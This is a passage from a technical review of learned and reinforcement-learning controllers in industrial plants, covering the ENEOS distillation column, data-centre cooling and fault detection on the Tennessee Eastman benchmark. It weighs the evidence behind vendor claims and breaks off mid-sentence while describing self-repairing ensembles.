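The researchers compared this with the same correction from an ordinary network. When the task was to raise the polymer concentration, the ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20 for the convex network, but the convex network lowered the cost more consistently. For the jacket temperature, the corrections from the two networks often went in opposite directions. As in the steam example, fitting past data well did not make a network reliable for choosing which way to move the valve.

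The tests used a simulated reactor with almost the same physics as HOFLON's, again with logs from PI controllers. A score of 0 in the table corresponds to the worst run in the log and 100 to the best:

| Controller | Start-up | Lower concentration | Raise concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the log | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation of the log | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
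| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the imitation controller, which had copied the slow responses that dominated the log. It barely changed IQL's average scores. On start-up, it lowered IQL's mean slightly but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1. That trade may be worthwhile in a plant, because operators are most likely to have to step in during the worst runs. But the worst score comes from a single run out of 100, so some of the gain may be luck.

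IQL came close to the best run in the log here but fell below the log's average in the HOFLON study. The two studies used different rewards, logs and implementations of IQL. The version here used neural networks to choose changes in the actuator settings, while the version in the HOFLON study used decision trees to choose the settings themselves. HOFLON therefore beat one implementation of IQL, and a better one might have closed much of the gap.

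Convex correction doesn't check whether an action is close to past data. The designers impose the bowl shape everywhere, so the network gives a clear direction even in states absent from that data, where nothing guarantees that the direction is right.

Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, use the log to set hard limits. Their plant is a rotating drum in a cigarette factory, where steam and water bring tobacco to the right moisture and temperature. An MPC program plans the moves with a model that updates itself as data arrive. Before each move, a search finds the most similar states in a database of successful operation and averages the actions taken in them, giving more weight to closer matches. The program must then keep its next action within a distance

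$$\Delta u=\max\left((\alpha+\beta C)\,|u_{ref}|,\;\delta\right)$$

of that average $u_{ref}$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are the designers' choice, and $C$ runs from 0 to 1 with the program's confidence in its model. Suppose that similar past states had a water flow of 200 litres an hour, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.15$. An uncertain model may then move the flow by 10 litres either way, and a confident one by 40.

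This idea is attractive because it gives the program the least freedom when its model is poorest. But the published test leaves out the search. Instead, Wu and colleagues set the reference to the action the factory had taken at that moment and allowed a deviation of about 10%, regardless of confidence.

The study used real factory records, with 32 batches for the initial model and 16 others for testing, but the controller never ran the drum. At each step it read the recorded state, proposed an action and predicted the result with its own model, then started the next step from the factory's record again. The predicted quality was better than the recorded quality, which is to be expected when a controller is evaluated with its own model. The predictions also leave out the random disturbances that scattered the real measurements. As written in the paper, the optimisation covers all seven model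 inputs, although two of them are disturbances, one being the moisture of the incoming tobacco. The results are a reason to try the method on the drum, but they are weak evidence that it would work there.

### When the right response is not in the log

A common objection to such restrictions is that they can prevent the right response to a new upset. If the reactor's cooling deteriorates and the temperature climbs past anything in the log, the right response may be to stop the initiator feed at once, which no past controller did. HOFLON's penalties would discourage this. Because the penalty grows with the square of the move, closing the feed in one move incurs four times the total penalty of closing it in four equal moves. On this reactor, the last of those four moves would come an hour and a half after the first. Limits of the kind that Wu and colleagues propose could rule out the immediate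 shutdown.

Restrictions can also reduce performance in ordinary operation. The HOFLON paper suggests that IQL scored lower partly because it stayed too close to past behaviour, and notes that earlier autoencoder-based methods can block useful improvements.

However, removing the restriction doesn't supply the missing knowledge. On the day of the upset, the true value of the 320 K jacket setting might be 20, but the program's estimates of 15 for that setting and 7 for 330 K would still be extrapolations. An unrestricted learner finds the right action only if its errors happen to leave that action with the highest estimate.

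The penalty also has less effect in a new state than the objection implies. If the current state is far from those in the log, $\phi$ may be large for every action HOFLON could take, and a penalty shared by all actions doesn't change which one ranks highest. The choice then depends on small differences in reconstruction error and on $\hat Q$, which is also extrapolating. Searching for similar past states has a related weakness, because the search always returns the nearest matches, even when they are far from the current state.

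The objection is correct that these controllers may respond badly to a new upset, but loosening the restriction is the wrong fix. The response has to come from something other than the log, such as a physical model, a fixed shutdown rule or an operator. A large $\phi$ could at least trigger the handoff, and the HOFLON paper lists this kind of diagnostic as future work. None of the three studies tests a new upset or discusses who would take over. If start-ups are being automated because experts are retiring, the operator who takes over a failing one may have run very few by hand.

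Where a good simulator exists, engineers can train a controller on a wider range of conditions before an upset occurs. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes adding simulated data for conditions that its data centres have not yet experienced. This helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate for conditions that nobody has measured.

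### Cooling a working data centre

HOFLON and convex correction have run only on simulated plants, and the tobacco controller has only made suggestions for recorded batches. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a controller of this kind to run the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre in closed loop. The team was from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the company Global Data Solutions.

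The team had limited operating data and no reliable simulator. Room temperatures are also hard to predict because the servers' workloads and locations change frequently. The team's controller combines offline reinforcement learning with a graph neural network, which represents a system as connected parts, and builds in some physical knowledge. This knowledge restricts the learner differently from HOFLON's penalty, because it can remain valid in conditions that the log doesn't cover.

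Zhan and colleagues report that the controller saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy in experiments totalling 2,000 hours, without violating any safety or operational constraint. They also evaluated it on a separate physical testbed. Cooling uses around 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy, so these savings would be roughly 4–8% of its total energy use.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulation can provide, because the controller had to respond to temperatures that its own actions had changed, in a real room with effects that a simulator might omit. The work also appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. By contrast, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier claim of a 40% reduction at Google drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The same paper notes that research on data-centre cooling has rarely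 used classical gradient-based optimisation. The savings therefore don't establish that a learned controller was necessary, since a conventional optimiser might have achieved some of them.

The safety result needs more caution than the energy result. If violations occurred at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours (83 days) without one would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every four weeks. Rare events, such as a cooling unit failing on the hottest day of the year, may not have occurred in that time. The result also applies to the whole installation, including any limits or backup controls around the learned controller, so we can't tell from it how the controller would have behaved without them.

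A server room also differs from a reactor in ways that probably make learning easier. Changing workloads take the room through many conditions in normal operation, so its log covers a wider range than a chemical plant's. A server room can overheat quickly if cooling stops, but it has no chemical reaction that speeds up as the temperature rises.

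## The ENEOS distillation column: four years under a learned controller

A learned controller has moved two valves on a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan for more than four years, compared with 2,000 hours, or just under three months, for the data-centre experiments. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was a unit of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The controller comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of distributed control systems.

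The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. It can run on steam or on waste heat from the plant. Operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible while holding the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings in the level can spoil the product. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the outside temperature. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which covers a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, reports that operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the job, first with ordinary DCS control and then with advanced process control, a category that includes MPC.

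That failure was part of the column's appeal to Sakura's team. He said they did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well, so they looked for a process that still needed frequent manual action.

### Eighteen months of commissioning

The project began in August 2020 with a simulator of the column. Yokogawa (2022) describes the plant model as generated from design information, whereas Sakura described a simulator built with actual plant data. Both may be right, since engineers often build a physical model from the design and then adjust it to match measurements. The physical model is more likely than the adjustments to stay accurate in conditions that rarely appear in the plant's data.

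A learning program developed a controller through repeated trials on the simulator. Engineers then ran the controller on past operating data to see what it would have done when problems occurred. They also gave it live measurements and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

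For the next six months the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS. This is a more demanding test than the shadow mode that the HOFLON paper proposes, in which engineers never see the states the new controller would take the plant to. With manual entry, accepted recommendations change the column's operation, so the shift caused by the controller's own actions starts to appear while operators can still refuse each move.

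The test is incomplete, though, because operators can refuse the moves that would have taken the column into unfamiliar conditions. Direct control began on 17 January 2022. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff remembers several phone calls over the following 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the controller. It was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of, even after six months of recommendations.

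During direct control, rule-based limits constrained the controller, and the DCS alarms and interlocks (logic that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators could switch the controller off, and the companies had planned responses to a malfunction. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* calls hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. The ENEOS team could partly avoid it by using conventional logic to enforce the limits.

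### What the program learns

The algorithm is called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018.

"Dynamic policy programming" is a cautious way of improving a policy. The policy $\pi$ gives each possible action $a$ in state $s$ a probability. The program estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and shifts the probabilities towards the better ones:

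$$\pi_{new}(a|s)\propto\pi_{old}(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. In the earlier reactor example, all three jacket settings had a true value of 10, but the program estimated them at 10, 7 and 15. A learner that always takes the maximum switches to the third setting at once. With equal starting probabilities and $\eta=0.1$, the rule above raises that setting's probability only from 33% to 49%. The program then tries the setting in the simulator, receives 10, and corrects its estimate before the policy puts nearly all its probability on that setting.

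"Kernel" refers to how the program estimates values for states it hasn't visited. It compares the present state with states $s_j$ from its practice runs:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_j w_j(a)\,k(s,s_j)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two states are, and the program learns the weights $w_j$. The common bell-shaped kernel equals 1 for identical states and falls towards zero as they become less alike. Far from every practised state, all the estimates therefore shrink towards zero and no longer favour one action over another. That is arguably better than a neural network's confident extrapolation, but the controller must still choose a valve position.

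"Factorial" means that the policy treats each valve as a separate factor. If two valves have 20 possible positions each, there are 400 combinations but only 40 single-valve choices. With ten valves, there are about 10 trillion combinations but only 200 single-valve choices. The policy may miss some benefits of particular combinations, but it can learn from far fewer practice runs.

Yokogawa's announcements omit the reward function used at Yokkaichi, the number of practice runs and the range of conditions in the simulator. The reward function determines how much steam the controller will use to keep the level steady.

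### How a simulator widens the training envelope

On a simulator, the program can give the column too little heat during a snowstorm and learn from how the level goes wrong, without risk to the plant. The plant's recorded data contains few such episodes. Training on a physics-based simulator also avoids the problem in the steam example, where the records made steam appear to cool the column, because the program chooses its own test moves and they need not follow a hidden change in the feed.

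All of this depends on the simulator being accurate where the plant has no data. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a newer FKDPP workflow in which deep learning generates the simulator from two years of process history. This saves a lot of engineering, but it brings back the problems of relying on plant records. The simulator has to extrapolate to any storm worse than those in its data. If it has wrongly learned that more steam cools the column, the controller will train on that error, and more training can't reveal it.

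Four years of good operation with the Yokkaichi simulator therefore provide little evidence about controllers trained on learned simulators. The difference will matter to more plants now that Yokogawa is making AI functions a standard part of its CENTUM control system, in a version on sale from 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa, 2026).

### The results and who reports them

Sakura said the controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. The wording in the 2022 announcement was slightly less absolute: "basically, no human intervention was required". Over the following year, the controller kept the process stable and used about 40% less steam than manual control had, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the feed composition changed daily. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in routine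 service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without what he called model-related problems.

The 40% steam saving is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023). If that were a quarter of all the steam the column used, the saving for the whole column would be 10%. The companies haven't published the actual share.

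The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the "same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But the customer story dates a new version of the model, with "even higher stability", to April 2022, just after such a shutdown. Perhaps the old version would have worked and the engineers simply had a better one ready, but the plant seems to have run mostly with a revised model after the changes. The claim is therefore weak evidence that a fixed controller tolerates the distribution shift caused by altered equipment.

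All of these figures come from the operator and the vendor. Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support, and JPT, a professional society's magazine, repeats the 2022 announcement in *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days*. Yokogawa (2025) reports that FKDPP won an innovation award from an independent panel of engineers, but the award doesn't verify the figures.

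The peer-reviewed work on this family of algorithms uses a simulated vinyl acetate plant. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) reports that a close relative of FKDPP learned a stable policy and increased production. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) used the same process to test a version that depends less on well-chosen learning parameters. There appears to be no peer-reviewed study of the Yokkaichi column and no outside audit of its data.

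The controller's length of service is still decent evidence that it works in normal conditions. ENEOS sells the butadiene or makes rubber from it, so it would have little reason to keep a controller that regularly spoiled the product. The exact savings and the absence of problems are known only from the companies' own statements.

### Choices that kept conditions familiar

The controller moves two valves on one column, so its actions can take the plant to only a limited range of new states. A controller for the whole butadiene unit could also change the column's feed by acting on equipment upstream, and engineers would find the results much harder to foresee.

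The task also leaves room for error. According to the plant's staff, the controller operates within 5% of the target level. Operators had managed the column with adjustments 15 minutes apart, which suggests that a poor move usually takes some time to do harm, unlike in a runaway reaction.

The rule-based limits add protection, though how much depends on the rules, which the companies haven't published. A limit on each valve's position stops extreme actions but doesn't guarantee a safe level, because a valve left slightly too far open all night can cause as much trouble as one that opens fully for ten minutes.

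One of the staff said that in case of trouble they could switch the controller off and return to "normal DCS operation". The plant's other loops would carry on, but an operator would have to set these two valves by hand, as before, because the conventional controllers had failed at the job. ENEOS therefore lacks what the Simplex design requires, a simpler automatic controller known to be able to take over the task.

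### Rare upsets and disused skill

The companies mention weather, changes in feed, and maintenance, but not a failed level sensor, a sudden loss of waste heat, or an emergency in a neighbouring unit while the controller was running. Such events may have happened without trouble, or operators may have switched the controller off first. A count of how often operators stopped it, and why, would be more informative than the absence of "model-related" problems, because a stop caused by a bad sensor might not count as one.

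Four years is a short time for observing rare events. Even if there were no serious problems in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they happen less often than about once every 16 months, by the same reasoning as for the data centre. The engineers also replaced the model at least once, so the new version has a shorter record than the installation.

The seasonal result has a similar limit. The controller worked across a 40°C swing in temperature, but the engineers knew the local climate and could have included the whole range in the simulator. Success over a year may mean that the training range was wide enough, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't show what happens outside that range. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle situations it has not previously encountered "to a certain extent", but nothing published about Yokkaichi indicates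 what that extent is.

The operators' manual skill is a growing concern because they must take over when the controller can't run the column. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, four years of automatic control replaced about 140,000 manual adjustments, each of which would have required someone to judge the level, the weather and the available waste heat. An operator who joined after early 2022 may never have made these adjustments for a full shift. Manual skill can fade with disuse, and ENEOS has published no measurements of how well its operators can still run the column by hand.

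The staff say that people can learn from watching the controller, which sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of. These moves could help people understand the column better, but they might also make a takeover harder, because the operator would inherit a combination of valve positions that nobody on the shift would have chosen. The staff also say that "a human cannot operate two valves at the same time", so the operator might be unable to continue the controller's strategy.

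Operators who once phoned to ask about stopping the controller now feel comfortable with it, and one member of staff put its reliability at "100%". Four uneventful years justify a good deal of confidence, but the operators were probably quicker to notice odd behaviour in January 2022, when they were still nervous. A plant could preserve some of its operators' skill and vigilance by scheduling regular shifts under manual control, though this would use some extra steam.

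### Fadhili and Scotford

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses FKDPP on a larger scale. Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that it and Aramco had commissioned several learned controllers there. They run the acid gas removal unit. In this unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then drives these gases out so the plant can reuse the solution.

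The commissioning resembled that at Yokkaichi. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers trained the controllers on a detailed simulator with a wide range of disturbances and checked how they behaved near operating limits. They then introduced them one subsection at a time, leaving the DCS's safety and interlock functions intact. Preliminary results show that amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%.

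Several controllers on one unit can disturb one another, a problem that Yokkaichi didn't have. If one changes the temperature or flow of the amine, the effect on the others depends on its policy, so retraining it can change the conditions they work in. Introducing the controllers in steps makes it easier to trace trouble to the latest addition, but the first may still have to work in conditions that didn't exist when engineers approved it. Engineer Live writes that the controllers can adapt to scenarios not explicitly included in training, but its article reports no test of this. It mentions a substantial reduction in manual interventions, so operators there still step in.

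Shell's project at its Scotford site in Canada addresses the upsets missing from the ENEOS record. AVEVA's conference summary *Shell: AI-driven autonomous plant operation for Shell Scotford* describes a controller for a column that separates monoethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze and polyester. The controller's training starts after the column has lost its feed, when a programmed sequence hands over control. The controller must stabilise the column in total reflux, with all the condensed vapour running back down and no product leaving, then restart it when the feed returns, using as little energy as possible.

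Shell's team trained the controller on a cut-down simulation and tested it on a version of the simulator that the plant uses to train operators. They compared the results with benchmark data from operators. In most cases the controller's performance was "highly satisfactory", and in some it controlled the process more tightly than the operators had.

Testing on a different simulator is a useful check because a controller that had exploited quirks of the cut-down version would probably do worse on the other. Both simulators may still share errors about how the real column behaves without feed. The minority of less satisfactory cases also matters more here than in steady operation, since each one could leave an operator with a half-started column. AVEVA, which sells the simulation software, reports no use on the live plant. Scotford therefore has training on upsets but no record of real operation,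 while ENEOS has a record of real operation without training on upsets.

### Which practitioners' doubts remain

In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak say that an industrial control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. They conclude that deep reinforcement learning, which uses multi-layer neural networks, is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They consider it more promising for tuning controllers, advising operators during upsets and transitions, and managing plant-wide disturbances such as weather.

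The ENEOS deployment doesn't contradict Badgwell and Bartusiak's main conclusion. Its learned controller replaced manual work, and Sakura advises leaving effective PID and advanced control alone. FKDPP as described above also uses kernels instead of deep networks. But the deployment goes beyond the uses Badgwell and Bartusiak favour, because the controller moves valves itself, and it shows that a plant can run this way for years. If Aramco published a comparison of the Fadhili controller with well-tuned MPC on the same unit, the results might challenge their conclusion more directly.

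Their requirement that control be offset-free is still mostly unresolved. A policy that responds only to the present state, without accumulating past error as a PID loop does, may settle permanently to one side of the setpoint. In the earlier steam example, operators who followed $u=-2T$ left the tray at $T=0.2d$, so a steady disturbance of five degrees kept it one degree too hot. The Yokkaichi controller's 5% band shows only that this column can tolerate some deviation, not that the controller avoids such offsets. The staff hope to narrow the band to about 2%.

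Nominal stability means that the controlled plant provably settles if it behaves as its model predicts. For the Yokkaichi column, years of stable running are arguably better evidence than a proof about a model, but that evidence doesn't transfer to other plants. Engineers elsewhere could check a proof's assumptions against their own equipment. With only ENEOS's record to go on, they can copy its commissioning procedure but still have to run many months of their own trials.

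Flexibility looks like the learned controller's weakest point. With MPC, an engineer can change a limit or take a valve out of service, and the program accounts for the change at its next step. ENEOS's staff were building a new model to control the level more tightly, which suggests that even a modest change of aim can require more training and review. In an upset, when a valve sticks or the safe range suddenly narrows, there would be no time for that, and the operator would have to take over the two valves by hand.

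## The Tennessee Eastman benchmark: detecting unfamiliar conditions

An operator who may have to take over two valves by hand needs early warning that the column is leaving familiar conditions. A monitoring program could give that warning, but plants have few recorded upsets to test one on. Researchers mostly test these programs on a simulated plant, because they can start a fault at a known minute and repeat it hundreds of times.

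The usual benchmark is the Tennessee Eastman process, which comes from Downs and Vogel's *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993). In this model, a reactor turns four gases (A, C, D and E) into two liquid products (G and H) and gives off heat. A condenser and a separator recover the liquid, a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a stripper cleans the product. The plant has 12 adjustable valves and 41 measurements. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed*, a guide for users, explains that without feedback control the plant soon leaves its permitted range and shuts down. Monitors tested on it therefore watch a process that controllers are already correcting.

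The original catalogue has 20 disturbances. Disturbances 1 to 7 are step changes, such as warmer cooling water or the loss of a feed. Disturbances 8 to 12 vary the feed or cooling water at random, 13 slowly changes the reaction rates, and 14 and 15 make cooling-water valves stick. The published list doesn't describe the last five. Some studies add a 21st, a feed valve stuck in one position.

*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls the Tennessee Eastman process the de facto benchmark of the past three decades, and *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses it to test language models on fault diagnosis. A shared test makes methods easier to compare, but after thirty years researchers know the faults it simulates well, and a plant's next upset may not resemble any of them.

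### Two ways for a reading to be unusual

Suppose that a monitor watches a column's steam valve opening and steam flow, each measured in standard deviations from its usual value. The two normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Hotelling's T², the distance that the heating-network program used to compare inputs with its training data, is then

$$T^2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2\times1.9}+\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2\times0.1}$$

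Principal component analysis (PCA) finds two directions in the data, called principal components. The variance is 1.9 along the component where valve and flow move together and 0.1 along the component where they move in opposite directions.

A reading of (1.5, 1.5) gives a T² of about 2.4, well below the 99% limit of about 9.2. A reading of (1.5, −1.5) gives 45. Each value is normal by itself, but less steam than usual flowing through a valve that is more open than usual suggests a blockage or a faulty sensor.

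With dozens of measurements, engineers usually keep only the first $p$ components, which describe the normal pattern, and use two statistics:

$$T^2=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i},\qquad SPE=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

Here $t_i$ is the reading's position along component $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the normal variance in that direction, and $\hat x$ is the reading reconstructed from the $p$ components alone. T² now measures how unusually far the reading lies within the normal pattern, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far it departs from that pattern.

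If the steam monitor keeps one component, a reading of (1.5, −1.5) has a T² of zero but an SPE of 4.5, above the 99% limit of about 0.66. A reading of (4, 4) has an SPE of zero but a T² of 16.8, above the limit of 6.6. With the second reading, the column is running much harder than usual, but valve and flow still match. A controller may handle this better than a change in the relation between valve and flow. HOFLON's autoencoder penalty is a nonlinear version of SPE.

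### What the monitors detect

*Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the two usual measures of a monitor's performance. The fault detection rate is the percentage of readings taken during a fault that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the percentage of normal readings that it flags. A monitor that flagged 1% of readings at random would score 1% on both.

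In *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, Rato and Reis (2013) adjusted every statistic's limit to give a 1% false alarm rate on a separate normal run, so that the comparison was fair. Their test runs contain 960 readings taken three minutes apart, and each fault starts after eight hours. Besides the PCA statistics, they tested their own method, which predicts the current reading from up to 51 minutes of earlier ones and applies T² to the prediction errors.

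In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on normal runs to reconstruct the last reading in a window of 50. A large reconstruction error suggests a fault. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

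| Fault | PCA T² | PCA SPE | T² on prediction errors | Graph network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: step in D feed temperature | 3.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.500 |
| 4: warmer or cooler reactor cooling water | 21.8% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 0.515 |
| 5: warmer or cooler condenser cooling water | 25.7% | 21.7% | 99.9% | 0.633 |
| 6: loss of A feed | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.912 |
| 9: random D feed temperature | 3.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.537 |
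| 13: drift in reaction rates | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 0.918 |
| 15: sticking condenser valve | 3.5% | 0.7% | 38.5% | 0.519 |

Most methods miss faults 3, 9 and 15. Rato and Reis note that the methods in a classic study, Russell, Chiang and Braatz's *Fault detection in industrial processes using canonical variate analysis* (2000), also failed to detect them. Many comparisons leave these faults out, and doing so here would raise the graph network's average AUC from 0.77 to 0.82.

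Missing a small change in feed temperature may not matter if the plant absorbs it without harm. Missing a sticking valve is more worrying, because the valve can go unnoticed in steady operation and then fail to move quickly enough in an upset.

Some recent papers claim better results on these faults. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) reports that its method detected fault 3 better than two alternatives when the fault was large. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) claims good results on faults 9 and 15 and an overall F1 score of 0.896, the best in its comparison. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faulty readings caught, so it isn't directly comparable with an AUC or a detection rate.

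Plain SPE, an older method, flagged 98% of readings during fault 4, while the newer graph network did little better than guessing. This is probably because Ammar Khodja and colleagues subtract the mean from each window to emphasize variations. Fault 4 leaves the cooling-water flow at a new steady level, and subtracting the mean removes that change from any window that begins after the flow has settled. The network also had help that a real plant couldn't provide. It trained only on normal runs, but the researchers used the faulty ones to choose which 35 of the 52 variables to keep.

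The detection rates also put an upper limit on the time to the first alarm. Each fault in Rato and Reis's test lasts for 800 readings. Their prediction-error statistic missed about one reading during fault 5, so it must have given an alarm within six minutes. It missed about 34 during the slow drift of fault 13, so the first alarm came within an hour and three-quarters of the fault's start. The graph network, as tested, computes a score only every 75 minutes, so an operator could wait more than an hour for an alarm even when the fault is obvious.

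An operator also needs to know where the fault is. Some researchers use the links that a graph network learns between sensors to help find the cause. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared these links with 22 known physical relations in the plant. At most two of the network's 30 strongest links matched a known relation, while ordinary correlations matched six.

### When production changes

The tests in the table keep the plant in one production mode, but the simulator has several. In one mode the plant makes equal amounts of G and H, and in another it makes 90% G. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. Like the controller, the detector has a training envelope, and it may treat a routine change in product mix as a fault.

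Training a monitor on all modes together can hide real faults. Suppose a temperature averages 100 degrees in one mode and 110 in another, with a standard deviation of one degree in each. A reading of 106 in the cooler mode is six standard deviations from normal. But in the combined data, the average is 105 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so 106 looks normal. Separate limits for each mode solve this only if the monitor has data from every mode and the current mode is known, so they don't help when the plant starts making a new product.

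### How feedback hides a fault

Feedback can hide fault 4, as it hid the deposits in the reboiler. Suppose warmer cooling water would raise the reactor temperature by two degrees, and each extra 10 percentage points of valve opening lowers it by one. The controller returns the temperature to its setpoint by opening the valve another 20 points. If the valve is normally 60% open, it is now 80% open and can offset only another two degrees of warming.

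*The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed* shows this by simulating 144 hours of normal operation followed by 108 hours of fault 4. On a T² chart of five controlled variables, including the reactor's temperature and pressure, the statistic crosses its limit only a few times after the fault begins. A chart of the five inputs that control them shows a clear change, because the cooling-water flow has increased.

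A chart that combines all the measurements can also mislead an operator. In Rato and Reis's test of fault 5, PCA's T² statistic was above its limit for only about ten of the 40 faulty hours. They warn that such a chart could make people think the process has recovered. Their own statistic stayed above its limit throughout.

*On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2020) suggests separate charts for the controlled variables and for the inputs that the controller adjusts. If only the inputs have shifted, the controller is probably compensating for something. The charts are harder to interpret when a learned controller keeps changing the setpoints, since both will then move even without a fault.

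Another approach is to track how strongly each valve affects the process. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) tests this on fault 7, a loss of feed pressure that the controller compensates for by changing a valve command. A linear model and a neural network both identified the correct valve in every test of that fault, so the neural network wasn't essential. Each estimate used 19.2 hours of data, so the method could reveal a slowly fouling reboiler but is far too slow for a handoff that takes minutes.

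### Unfamiliar, uncertain or getting worse

T² and SPE show whether the controller's input is unfamiliar. Engineers may also want to know whether the controller is uncertain about what to do and whether control is getting worse. The answers to these three questions can differ. For example, a controller may handle an unusually cold day well, and an alarm about unfamiliar weather would then be of little use to the operator.

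The opposite case is more dangerous. The controller that had wrongly learned that steam cools the column started from an ordinary reading. Its data all agreed and so gave no grounds for uncertainty, which left the growing error as the only abnormal sign.

A performance monitor would track that error, perhaps by dividing the average squared error over the past hour by the average from a period when the loop worked well. If the typical error doubles, the ratio rises to four. The ratio measures what the operator cares about and requires no assumption about why the controller is failing. But it rises only after the column's error has grown, and in the steam example a warning at five degrees would leave time for only one decision before the error reached 25. The monitor also has to track how much travel the valves have left.

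### Disagreement between controllers

Engineers can estimate a controller's uncertainty by training several networks on the same task, with different random starting values or different parts of the data. If five networks recommend steam valve openings between 48% and 52%, the data probably determine the answer well. If their recommendations range from 30% to 75%, the state is probably unfamiliar, and the program can hand control to the operator.

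This fails when the networks make the same mistake. Five networks trained on the misleading steam records would all learn the wrong slope and agree closely. Networks of the same design may also extrapolate in the same direction. With the bell-shaped kernels described for the Yokkaichi controller, every member's estimates shrink towards zero far from the states it was trained on, so the members could agree most closely where they have the least training data.

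### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its predictions. For example, a model that predicts the tray temperature might be tested on 199 readings that were not used to train it. When the 199 errors are ranked from smallest to largest, the 190th might be 0.8 degrees. The next error is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is no larger than 0.8 degrees is at least 190/200, or 95%. This works for any model, but a poor one will have a wide margin. A controller could keep its predicted temperature at least 0.8 degrees away from a safety limit.

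The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new readings is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this requirement. If the errors follow a normal distribution and a fouled reboiler doubles their spread, a 95% margin covers only about 67% of readings. The calculated margin is still 0.8 degrees, so the controller runs too close to its limit. Even without a shift, successive readings from a plant depend on one another, so the guarantee is only approximate.

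The 95% coverage is also an average over all conditions. If upsets make up 2% of the readings, the margin could fail during every upset and still cover 95% of readings overall.

If 30% of recent readings fall outside a margin that should miss only 5%, conditions have probably changed. Some versions of the method widen the margin after each miss, which can restore the average coverage over time. However, the controller is still relying on the old margin when the first misses happen.

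### Ensembles that repair themselves

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble that corrects its own members while it runs. The tests use simulated walking robots with sensor faults that can also occur in a plant.

Each network in the ensemble sees a different random selection of the sensors, so a broken sensor confuses only some of them. Every member outputs a recommended action $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$, which is high when the member is unsure. The program combines them one at a time:

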